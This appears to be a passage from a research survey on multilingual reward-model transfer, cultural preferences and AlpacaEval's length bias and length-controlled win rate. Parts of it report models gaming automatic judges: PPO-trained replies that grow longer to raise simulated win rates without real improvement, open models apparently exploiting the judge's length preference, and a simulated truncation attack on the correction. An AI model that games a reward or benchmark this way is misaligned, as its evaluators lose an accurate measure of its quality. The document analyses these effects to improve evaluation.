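An English-trained reward model gets all its Korean from the base model, so the base model's knowledge must matter. But the evidence that preserving that knowledge causes the higher accuracy is a correlation across a handful of models. The Korean data was also machine-translated, and bad translations could have disturbed the representations, which would make the change in $f$ a symptom of noisy data.

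Wu and colleagues' results allow a better test of translation noise, because they also trained reward models on machine-translated ratings. Averaged over all 30 language pairs, using the source-language reward model directly gave a win rate of 58.8%, and translating its training data first gave 57.5%. The gap is much larger when English is the source. These are PaLM-2-L's win rates for best-of-n summaries:

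| Target language | English ratings, used directly | English ratings, translated | Ratings in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 56.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 |
| Spanish | 66.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| Russian | 70.7 | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| Turkish | 67.2 | 64.5 | 60.4 |
| Vietnamese | 63.1 | 53.1 | 58.0 |
| Average | 64.7 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

The first two columns of win rates come from the same human judgements, so better English raters can't explain the 6-point difference between them. Either translation damaged the data, or a reward model does worse when it is trained and used in the same language. Wu and colleagues favour the second explanation, which fits their hypothesis about same-language quirks. In their test, word counts alone predicted rewards slightly better when the reward model scored the language it was trained in ($R^2$ of 0.65 against 0.63), but that difference is too small to be strong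 evidence. Translation noise seems the simpler explanation, and it applies directly to Hong and colleagues' experiment, where every target-language reward model was trained on translations.

Their test sets were also translations, which probably lowered every model's scores. All twelve target-language reward models were more accurate on the original English RewardBench than on the version in their own language. The Chinese-trained Llama model scored 86.6% on the Reasoning items in English and 52.6% on the same items in Chinese. Some of the difference may reflect the base models' better English, and some may come from translation errors. Translation errors can't explain all of it, because the English-trained model scored 79.3% on the Chinese version. Wu and colleagues' results are less open to this objection, since their summaries and dialogues were not translated from an English test.

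English data may be better or more plentiful. Seahorse has about 14,000 English training ratings and between 7,700 and 8,700 in each other language. Wu and colleagues suggest that English annotators may also be more reliable. But in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a reward model trained on English annotations was more influenced by reply length than one trained on multilingual annotations.

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, compared training languages using data of roughly equal quality. They trained models on puzzles that a program generates in 14 languages and checks automatically, without preference data or a reward model. On the kinds of puzzle used in training, models generally did best when trained in the test language, and English was often not the best substitute. Training in Swahili raised Swahili accuracy by 32.2 points, compared with 17.3 for training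 in English. The training language mattered much less on new kinds of puzzle. For example, training in German and training in English each raised German accuracy by 8.7 points. These results make it unlikely that English is inherently the best language to train in, although solving puzzles is a different skill from predicting preferences.

The evidence supports using an English reward model when the alternative is machine-translated data or a small set of local ratings. Neither experiment compared English preference data with an equally large and carefully collected set from native speakers of the target language.

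### Preferences that English data doesn't contain

Wu and colleagues expect transfer to work less well where the quality of a reply depends on culture. Japanese politeness is an example. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) includes test items in which the wrong answers mean the same as the right one but use a verb form with the wrong level of politeness, for instance when a junior employee addresses a client's senior manager. The English translations of these answers could be identical, so an English preference pair couldn't teach the difference. The base model might have learned it from Japanese text, but English preference training doesn't train the reward model to use it.

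Native speakers don't always agree on such choices either. In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025), annotators decided whether they would use honorific forms when writing about 100 Wikipedia subjects. Their agreement score was 0.75 in Hindi and 0.60 in Bengali. Anyone collecting local preferences therefore also has to decide whose preferences to use.

The most direct evidence from native annotators comes from Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*. They collected questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, such as social norms, proverbs and everyday habits, and had native speakers rate models' replies from 1 to 10. The best and worst replies to each question became preference pairs for DPO, with no separate reward model. They compared the results with DPO on general preference data, using four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on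 Chinese questions, for example, changed as follows:

| Preference data | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.78 |
| OpenOrca, translated from English | 3.26 |
| UltraFeedback, translated from English | 4.16 |
| HelpSteer3, human annotations of general chats | 3.28 |
| CARE, native ratings of cultural questions | 4.89 |

CARE gave the best DPO result in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and culture. This doesn't isolate the effect of native annotators, because the CARE training questions also resemble the test questions. HelpSteer3's Chinese data is also human-annotated and not translated, but it lowered the Chinese score of three of the four models, which suggests that the subject matter is important. GPT-4o graded the replies, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native annotators.

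Guo and colleagues also found that some local knowledge is scarce in written text. Their Chinese annotators knew the answers to all the questions about everyday common sense, but the best page among the top ten Google results scored only 2.9 out of 10 on average. A base model trained on web text may therefore lack knowledge that an English-trained reward model built on it would need.

Accuracy on translated pairs poorly predicts how a reward model handles such questions. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a test in which a reward model must pick the one culturally appropriate reply out of four, for ten cultures. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against 17 different reward models and measured how well each policy answered cultural questions. The reward models' accuracy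 on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in those results, while accuracy on CARB explained more than 60%. GPT-4o helped build CARB and graded two of the three final tests, which could inflate the link, but the link also held on the third test, which has fixed answers.

In another experiment, general reward models picked worse replies than random selection did. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, wrote social scenarios for 19 cultures without stating the relevant norm, and trained scalar reward models to score replies for cultural appropriateness. They compared these with seven general reward models by best-of-n selection on CultureForest, a separate benchmark. A randomly chosen reply scored 56.9. The general reward models' picks scored between 55.3 and 56.7 when choosing from 8 replies, and between 54.5 and 56.2 when choosing from 16. All seven scored lower with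 16, as one would expect if their rewards favour something that lowers a reply's score on this test. Picks by the CRISP reward model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 58.7 with 8 replies and 58.9 with 16.

Yuan and colleagues also used GRPO to train the chat model Qwen3-4B against a general reward model from the Skywork-V2 family. The chat model's CultureForest score fell from 56.2 to 24.0, while its score on the team's own test of cultural behaviour rose from 3.27 to 3.52 out of 5. A fall that large probably has a cause beyond cultural misjudgement, such as replies in a form that the CultureForest grading penalises. Training against the CRISP reward model raised both scores. However, GPT-5.6 Sol both provided the CRISP preference labels and graded the team's own test, so the experiment supports culture-specific rewards but does not show what native annotators would add.

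The same problem exists within English. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) finds that reward models predict preferences less accurately on a test written in African American Language than on the same test in mainstream English. One explanation it offers is that preference datasets contain too little of the dialect.

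## AlpacaEval: how the win rate is computed and how verbosity moves it

Hong and colleagues scored their chat models on translated AlpacaEval prompts, and much other research on preference training reports win rates on the English original. The benchmark began as a quick check on models that a Stanford group was developing.

One of those models was Alpaca, which Stanford CRFM (*Alpaca*, 2023) made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 example answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The group also built *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for RLHF research. It replaced human annotators with prompted language models so that researchers could try out training methods cheaply, and it scored the resulting models by their win rate against text-davinci-003. AlpacaEval made that scoring step a separate tool.

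### 805 prompts and two replies to each

The prompts come from five public test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from OpenAssistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. Typical examples are questions about the causes of the Great Depression and requests for help with handwriting. Dubois, Li and colleagues wanted the set to resemble the prompts that visitors typed into Alpaca's web demo, which they couldn't publish for privacy reasons. As a check, they scored 11 systems on 200 of the demo prompts, and the win rates closely matched those on the public set ($r^2$ = 0.97). The same simulated judges scored both sets, so the match is evidence only about the prompts. The systems also ranged so widely, from raw LLaMA to GPT-4, that most sensible sets of prompts would rank them in roughly the right order.

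According to the project's *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI, the software pairs the evaluated model's one reply to each of 805 prompts with a stored reply from the baseline, shows the judge the two replies in random order, and averages the verdicts.

AlpacaEval randomizes the order of the two replies because judges tend to prefer the first one they see. The judge sees each pair in only one order, so this tendency still affects single verdicts, but it roughly cancels in the average. According to a copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, the prompt determines the random order. Every evaluated model therefore gets the same position on the same prompt, which makes comparisons between models a little fairer.

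Version 2, released in January 2024, changed the baseline, the judge and the form of the verdict. The win rates in the last two rows come from the documentation and from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024).

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 Preview |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Preview |
| Verdict | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | Probability from 0 to 1 |
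| Win rate of GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Win rate of Alpaca 7B | 26.5% | 2.6% |

GPT-4 Preview is an early release of GPT-4 Turbo. In version 1, the judge wrote out a ranking of the two replies. In version 2, it writes a single token that names the better one, and the software reads the probability the judge gave each of the two possible tokens.

The new baseline left strong models room to score higher, since GPT-4 had been beating text-davinci-003 on almost every prompt. It also compressed the scores of weak models. Alpaca 7B and Falcon 7B Instruct are only half a point apart in version 2, at 2.6% and 2.1%, so a researcher improving a small model may see little change in its win rate. A win rate is hard to interpret without the version number, and AlpacaFarm's win rates are on a different scale again. AlpacaFarm capped replies at 300 tokens and used a pool of 13 simulated annotators, while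 AlpacaEval allows 2,000 tokens, uses one judge and has longer baseline replies.

Researchers can no longer run version 2 exactly as its designers did. According to a post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI shut off API access to GPT-4 Preview on 26 March 2026. The baseline's stored replies still exist, but new evaluations need a different judge, which may give different win rates.

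### How well the judge agrees with people

The designers validated the judge with about 20,000 human judgements. In 17,701 of them, crowd workers compared a reply from one of 22 models with text-davinci-003's reply. The other 2,596 come from about 650 pairs, each judged by four people. The designers used these to measure how often one person agrees with the majority of the other three, and they measured the judge's agreement with people in the same way.

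| | One person | Version 1 judge | Always choosing the longer reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 65.7% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Cost per 1,000 pairs | $300 | $13.60 | $0 |
| Time per 1,000 pairs | 10 hours | 24 minutes | none |
| Chooses the longer reply | 64% | 68% | 100% |

Scoring one model on the full set costs $242 with human judges and less than $10 with the version 2 judge, which takes under three minutes. Human evaluation after every training run is impractical, so without an automatic judge, developers often wouldn't evaluate open-ended replies at all during development.

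GPT-4 agrees with the human majority more often than a single person does, but this doesn't make it a better judge. Its advantage on single pairs is largely lower random error, and averaging over 805 prompts removes most random error anyway. A single human verdict differs from the majority of the others 34.3% of the time. The corresponding figure for GPT-4, measured against its own verdicts on repeated runs, is 14.6%. GPT-4's most frequent verdict also differs from people's on 28.4% of pairs. The designers think this overstates the true disagreement, since four human votes are too few to settle what people prefer, but some of the disagreement must be systematic.

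In the last column of the table, always picking the longer reply, regardless of content, comes within 3.5 points of a person and 7 points of GPT-4.

The human judgments used as the standard also have weaknesses. Dubois, Li and colleagues chose 16 crowd workers whose test answers agreed with the researchers' answers more than 70% of the time, and later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. Dropping that worker was reasonable, because someone who agrees at chance level is probably guessing, but it means the human data isn't fully independent of the model it was meant to check.

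Judges and people agree more on the order of models than on single pairs. Across the 22 models, the correlation between the version 1 judge's win rates and the human ones is 0.94. The win rates themselves can still differ. When AlpacaFarm's simulated judges and people scored the same replies, GPT-4 won 79.0% of the time with the judges and 69.8% with people. The figures were 61.4% and 52.9% for ChatGPT, and 24.4% and 32.5% for the weaker text-davinci-001. All three human figures are closer to 50%, as expected if human verdicts contain more random error. A 79% win rate from a judge therefore does not imply that people would prefer the model's replies 79% of the time.

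### Sampling error

Even a perfect judge would give a slightly different win rate on a different set of 805 prompts. If each verdict is a win or a loss and the true win rate is $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} = 0.0176,$$

or about 1.8 percentage points at a 50% win rate. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times this, about 3.5 points. A model that scores 52% against the baseline may therefore be no better than the baseline. The error shrinks toward the ends of the scale, and at GPT-4's 95.3% in version 1 it was 0.7 points.

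For two models that are both compared with the baseline, the margin depends on how similar their results are. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times larger, or 2.5 points, and the 95% margin would be 4.9. But both models answer the same prompts and face the same baseline replies, so they tend to win and lose on the same ones. With a correlation $\rho$ between their verdicts, the standard error of the difference is

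$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = 1.76 \times \sqrt{2(1-\rho)} \text{ points}.$$

At ρ = 0.5 this is back to 1.8 points. Researchers get this gain only if they compare the models prompt by prompt with a paired test, which requires more than the published win rates.

Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting wins and losses also reduces the standard error. If the judge gives a probability of 0.7 on half the prompts and 0.3 on the other half, the win rate is 50% and the standard error is 0.7 points, because the probabilities vary much less than wins and losses would. If the probabilities are always close to 0 or 1, the standard error barely falls.

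In the designers' paired tests on 13 models, 150 prompts were enough to separate 74 of the 78 possible pairs. This result is less useful to most users because the models tested were mostly far apart, while a developer usually compares two versions of the same model. The designers also found that the Self-Instruct prompts, the largest of the five groups, separated models least well when each group contributed the same number of prompts.

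None of these margins covers a consistent error by the judge, such as undeserved credit for length.

### Concise and verbose versions of the same model

To find out how much length matters, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues ran the same models under different instructions. In the verbose condition they told the model: "Answer with as much detail as possible." In the concise condition they asked it to be as brief as it could while keeping all the information the answer needed. The raw win rates against GPT-4 Preview's standard replies moved a long way:

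| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-4 Preview's win rate against itself varied by 41 points, more than 20 times the standard error above. The same instruction also changed the order of models. Mixtral scored higher than Claude 2.1 when both had standard prompts, but verbose Claude scored 6 points above standard Mixtral. Verbose Claude also scored slightly higher than concise GPT-4 Preview, although GPT-4 Preview scored much higher than Claude when both had standard prompts.

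The 41 points combine the effect of length with the effect of any content added or lost, and the experiment can't separate the two. A verbose reply may contain something useful that the standard reply left out, and a concise reply may drop something the user needed, whatever the instruction asked for. But the model's knowledge and abilities were the same in all three conditions, so whatever the mix of length and content, it is misleading to read a win rate as a measure of the model alone rather than of the model plus one line of instructions.

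Length seems to help a reply that is already passable, but it isn't enough to win on its own. In AlpacaFarm, raw LLaMA 7B wrote the longest replies of any system, averaging 951 characters, but won only 11.3% of comparisons with simulated judges and 6.5% with human judges.

### Why the designers left length alone

Dubois, Li and colleagues knew about the preference for long replies. In their data, people chose the longer reply 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. People also preferred replies with lists (69%, against 63% for the simulated annotators). AlpacaFarm was designed to imitate human annotators, so a judge with the same preferences served that purpose. Correcting for length would have made the imitation less accurate.

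Dubois, Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to reply in fewer than 1,000 characters so that its replies would be comparable with the other models'. Its replies averaged 333 characters, and crowd workers gave it a lower win rate (52.9%) than a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on human preferences (55.1%), whose replies were about twice as long. The researchers thought length probably explained the result. On an early version of AlpacaEval, where ChatGPT had no length limit, it scored 89% and the PPO model 44%, although the judge and the baseline replies had also changed.

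The crowd workers' preference for longer replies may not have been worth copying. The annotation guidelines told the workers, who got 25 cents per comparison, that each one would usually take no more than a minute. Checking the facts in a long reply takes longer than that, while its length and layout are visible at a glance. The project's documentation on PyPI acknowledges that these workers often favoured style over factual accuracy, and suggests that the length preference may come from the annotation process rather than from what people want.

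### What changes when developers optimise for the score

A judge with a length bias can still rank models correctly if their replies are about equally long, because the bias then cancels, or if the better models happen to write longer replies. Neither condition holds once developers try to raise the score.

Suppose a model wins 50% of comparisons with the baseline, and 500 extra characters add 0.5 to the log odds that the judge prefers its reply. A real improvement that adds 0.3 to the log odds raises the win rate to 57%, while only lengthening the replies by 500 characters raises it to 62%. Lengthening replies is also far easier, and reinforcement learning can do it without anyone intending it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues similarly argue that length may predict human preference at first and then stop predicting it as developers optimise for the metric.

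The human data also covers only a limited range of lengths. Most systems in AlpacaFarm averaged between 280 and 700 characters per reply. By March 2024, replies on the leaderboard averaged 2,049 characters for GPT-4 Preview and 2,616 for a Mistral model from Snorkel that used DPO and best-of-16 selection. The Snorkel model's raw win rate was 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus, which had 29.0% and averaged 1,388 characters. People who prefer the longer replies within AlpacaFarm's range may not prefer longer replies at these lengths, so the finding that people share the judge's bias may not apply to them.

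AlpacaFarm includes a case where the simulated win rate rose by 10 points but people saw no improvement. Dubois, Li and colleagues trained a LLaMA 7B model with PPO on preferences from the simulated annotators, and its win rate with simulated judges rose from 36.7% to 46.8%. When people compared the best of these PPO models with the same baseline, its win rate was 43%, against 44% for the model before training. The same 13 prompted models supplied the training preferences and judged the result, so PPO could have learned preferences specific to those models.

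The replies grew during this training, from 278 characters to 638 after 20 steps of PPO and 863 after 80. When asked who made Berlin, the model gave one vague sentence before training and a long history afterward, in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it. Dubois, Li and colleagues say they can't tell whether training improved the models' knowledge or factual accuracy.

Length can't be the full explanation, since people liked longer replies too. Noise in the training preferences probably contributed. The researchers had reversed a quarter of the simulated labels to imitate human inconsistency. When they trained on labels from a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt instead, the win rate with human judges rose to 50%. Training on human preferences brought it to 55%.

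Training on noisy preferences, whether simulated or human, led to reward overoptimisation. PPO's win rate peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps and then fell. With GPT-4's consistent preferences and GPT-4 as judge, the win rate did not fall. A developer relying on that result would have trained for much too long and would also have concluded, contrary to the human results, that best-of-1,024 selection was far better than PPO.

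This failure affected one score for one model, and the simulator did better at its intended task of comparing training methods. Methods that did well with simulated preferences and judges mostly also did well with human ones, and PPO was at or near the top in both. A win rate can therefore be useful for choosing which method to try even when it is a poor measure of whether the resulting model is more helpful.

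In March 2024, the AlpacaEval team made a regression-based correction for length the default. The raw win rate is still available alongside it.

### Limits of the prompts

Every AlpacaEval prompt is a single turn, so the benchmark never tests whether a model remembers an earlier instruction or recovers from a misunderstanding. The format probably also favours long replies, because one reply has to cover everything the judge might look for. In a conversation, a user who gets a short answer can ask for more, and a model can ask what the user meant.

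Most of the prompts are also fairly easy. The documentation warns that this probably makes the best proprietary models look closer to open ones than they are, because harder prompts would separate them more. On an easy prompt, two competent models may give equally correct answers, which leaves the judge little to compare except style and detail.

AlpacaEval's prompts are in English, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues measured the effect of verbosity only in English. Verbosity could also affect win rates on translated prompts, such as those of Hong and colleagues in Spanish and Korean, but by an unknown amount.

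Finally, anyone can download the prompts and the baseline's replies. Developers generate and submit their own replies, and the maintainers rerun only models that reach the top five. There is no hidden test set to catch a model tuned to these 805 prompts, and tuning can happen without bad intent. For example, a developer might score ten equally good checkpoints and report the best. If the checkpoints' errors are independent, with a standard error of 1.8 points, the reported win rate will be about 2.7 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller for checkpoints from one run, because they share much of their error, but it adds to whatever the model has gained from length.

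## The length-controlled win rate and what it leaves uncorrected

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates the win rate a model would have if its replies were as long as the baseline's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues compute it from the judge's existing verdicts, so it requires no new replies or further calls to the judge.

### The regression

The method assumes that a model influences the verdict in two ways: directly, through the quality of its replies, and indirectly, through their length. To separate the two, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's probability of preferring the evaluated model's reply. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, the regression predicts

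$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big),$$

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two replies, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference across prompts.

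The model term is the model's overall lead over the baseline, in log odds. In the length term, φ is the strength of the length effect, and tanh keeps the standardised length difference between −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and the ψ values set how strongly that difficulty affects each model's results. Including prompt difficulty makes the other estimates more precise, even though difficulty isn't a bias.

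The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term at zero:

$$\text{win rate}_{LC} = 100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big).$$

Take a model term of −0.2, a φ of 0.8, no instruction term, and a reply one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) = 0.76, the raw and corrected win rates are

$$\sigma(-0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.76) = \sigma(0.41) = 60\%, \qquad \sigma(-0.2) = 45\%.$$

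The judge prefers this model's replies to the baseline's, but the regression attributes the whole lead to length and estimates a win rate of 45% at equal length. That corrected figure would stay the same if the model's replies were longer or shorter, but the raw win rate would change. It would be 64% if the replies were two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, with any further length adding less than a point, and 31% if they were one standard deviation shorter.

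Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each prompt from all the models on the leaderboard. They then hold those values fixed and fit each model separately, which leaves only three numbers per model to estimate from 805 verdicts. Because the fits are separate, adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. Swapping the model and the baseline reverses the sign of every term, so the two win rates add to 100%, and a model compared with itself scores 50%. The fitted terms also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, including pairs the judge never compared.

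### Changes to the scores

Dubois and colleagues applied the correction to the models they had prompted to be concise or verbose, with these results:

| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% |

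Length control reduced the range of GPT-4 Preview's win rates from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's from 11 points to less than 1. The other models changed much less. Claude 2.1's range fell from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly, although it shrank relative to the model's scores, which roughly doubled. One line of instructions can still affect the ranking. Claude 2.1 is 5 points behind the June 2023 GPT-4 when both have standard prompts, but Claude prompted to be verbose matches GPT-4 with a standard prompt.

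On the leaderboard, the correction mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter replies, and hurt open models trained on preferences:

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Raw | Length-controlled | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6% | 38.1% | 8 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | 10 |
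| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | 20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual KTO Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| PairRM Yi 34B | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | −8 |

Controlling for length moved Claude 3 Opus from 6 points behind Snorkel's model to 10 points ahead. Dubois and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias. It is also consistent with preference training having lengthened the replies without anyone targeting the benchmark.

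Two models with replies of the same length can receive different corrections, because each model has its own φ. Qwen1.5 72B gained 10.1 points with replies averaging 1,549 characters, while Mistral Medium gained only 6.8 with slightly shorter ones. Dubois and colleagues also report that the correction raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

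### Attacks on the correction, and two alternatives

A developer might try to exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues simulated one such attack by cutting GPT-4's replies to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of replies had a raw win rate of 3.7%. Because almost every loss came from a very short reply, a regression without protection against this attack attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

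To limit this, AlpacaEval adds a small regularisation penalty on large values of φ. The regression then explains poor results through the model term first and uses length only for the remainder. The penalty cut the attacked score to 12.2% and barely affected ordinary models. That score is still more than three times the raw score, but the attack would be a poor way to cheat, since the GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard all had corrected scores above 30% without it.

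Others had suggested simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for prompts where the model's reply is longer than the baseline's and one for prompts where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average length difference.

| | Spread across verbosity prompts | Points gained by the truncation attack |
|---|---|---|
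| Raw | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 |

The spread is the standard deviation over the concise, standard and verbose prompts, relative to the size of the scores. Balancing does badly against truncation because a few replies can count for half the score. Suppose 5 replies are longer than the baseline's and win 90% of the time, while the other 800 are shorter and win 3%. The raw win rate is 3.5%, but the balanced win rate is 46.5%.

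Normalisation is harder to attack than the regression, but it loses the properties that make a win rate easy to read, such as the two models' scores adding up to 100%. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression for this reason and because it did slightly better on everything except resistance to attack.

Different corrections can also produce different winners. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had three recent models judge AlpacaEval replies and checked some of the resulting rankings with two length adjustments. One fitted a separate logistic regression for each model, and the other used only prompts where the reply was within 25% of the baseline's length. All three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5 on raw win rates, but Claude's replies were 43% shorter, and after adjustment the winner depended on the judge and the method. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, Gemini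 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked above the larger Flash on the length-matched prompts but below it under the regression. Qwen3-Next-80B stayed ahead of the larger Qwen3-235B under both adjustments with every judge, so its longer replies can't explain the lead.

### Models whose replies are always long

The regression can separate length from quality only if a model's replies vary enough in length relative to the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If a model's replies are about 500 characters longer than the baseline's on every prompt, with a standard deviation of 100, the standardised difference is around 5, where tanh is practically 1. The length term then has nearly the same value on every prompt, so the verdicts determine only the sum of the model term and the length term, and the split between them depends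 on the regularisation.

According to the paper, this may have happened to one of its own models, a Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on a stronger model's replies. Training had made its replies 1,883 characters longer on average, and its corrected win rate looked too high given its result on MixEval-Hard, a test that compares replies with known answers.

### Length and information

The correction treats length as a nuisance variable, but people usually write more because they have more to say. A regression that contains only a character count can't distinguish an additional fact from padding.

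Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality that a judge perceives into two parts:

$$\text{quality} \propto \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}.$$

Desirability is the probability that the judge finds the reply acceptable. It depends on features such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and Hu and colleagues define it as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the reply, which they measure as conditional entropy (roughly, how much the reply contains that the prompt doesn't already determine). Longer replies tend to contain more information, and on this account that is why judges prefer them.

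Hu and colleagues tested desirability and amount of information separately, with GPT-4 Preview as the evaluated model, the baseline and the judge. They first varied desirability while keeping entropy about the same. Instructions to be biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of trivia brought the win rate far below 50%, and instructions to be relevant or logical raised it above 50%. Pasting the same reply three times lowered the win rate, even though it tripled the length. When they then varied the amount of information, concise replies won 16.0% of comparisons and detailed ones won 65.8%.

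The copy-and-paste result is good evidence that GPT-4 Preview does not reward length itself. But the pasted replies had a much higher win rate with Llama 3 8B as the judge, so a weaker judge may respond to length more directly.

The evidence for the split into desirability and information mass is weaker. The model assumes that the two parts add up, and information mass, measured by entropy, doesn't show whether the user wanted the information. The replies full of trivia had about as much entropy as the normal ones, and the model accounts for their losses only by classing them as undesirable.

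Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Preview to keep its replies within certain word ranges and compared them with its standard replies, which average 364 words:

| Words requested | Mean words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

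The raw win rate falls again in the longest range, so even this judge penalizes some replies for being too long. The tanh term can level off but can't reverse, so it doesn't fit this pattern.

The same model wrote all the replies, so a correction that isolated the model's ability would give about 50% in every row. The length-controlled win rate is within 7 points of 50% in the first four rows and 14 points away in the last. Replies of 913 words are almost never as short as the baseline's, so the regression probably had few equal-length comparisons to fit, as with the consistently long models above.

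### Comparing replies of similar length

Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which changes the baseline instead of correcting the score afterwards. GPT-4 Preview answers every prompt five times, once in each of the word ranges above, and the judge compares the evaluated model's reply with the baseline reply from the same range.

To test it, they recruited 25 researchers and professionals in the technology industry who knew language models well. Five of them judged each pair. The table shows win rates for GPT-4 Preview under three instructions, the last of which asks for a detailed, relevant and logical answer:

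| | Concise | Detailed | Detailed, relevant and logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline, people | 10.8% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| Standard baseline, judge | 16.0% | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| Standard baseline, length-controlled | 35.2% | 54.1% | 49.4% |
| Length-matched baseline, people | 29.6% | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Length-matched baseline, judge | 28.4% | 55.4% | 57.8% |

When the responses are of similar length, the judge's win rate is within about a point of the human win rate. With the standard baseline, the length-controlled win rate differs from the human one by 7 to 24 points, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the length correction is unreliable.

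This comparison isn't quite fair, because the people in the first row saw the replies at their real lengths, while the length-controlled win rate estimates what would happen at equal length. The human results with the length-matched baseline are a better standard, and the corrected win rates differ from them by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. In the last column, people preferred the improved replies even at similar length, but the correction removed the whole gain. The correction also seems to score very short replies too high. For concise replies from Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, the corrected win rates were 25.7% and 31.0%, compared with 7.2% and 8.6% from people who saw the length-matched baseline.

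AdapAlpaca has weaknesses too. Each range is 200 words wide, so a 590-word reply can be compared with a 410-word one. Hu and colleagues also note that fitting an answer into a range can change its quality. GPT-4 Preview might write a poor 900-word answer to a question that needs 50 words, and a long-winded model would then be compared with a weaker answer.

The length-matched baseline is still useful for estimating how much of a training gain comes from length. Hu and colleagues compared the open Tülu 2 chat models before and after DPO, which had lengthened their replies by about 80 words:

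| Model size | Length before and after (words) | Gain, standard baseline | Gain, length-matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 to 283 | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 193 to 277 | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 184 to 267 | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

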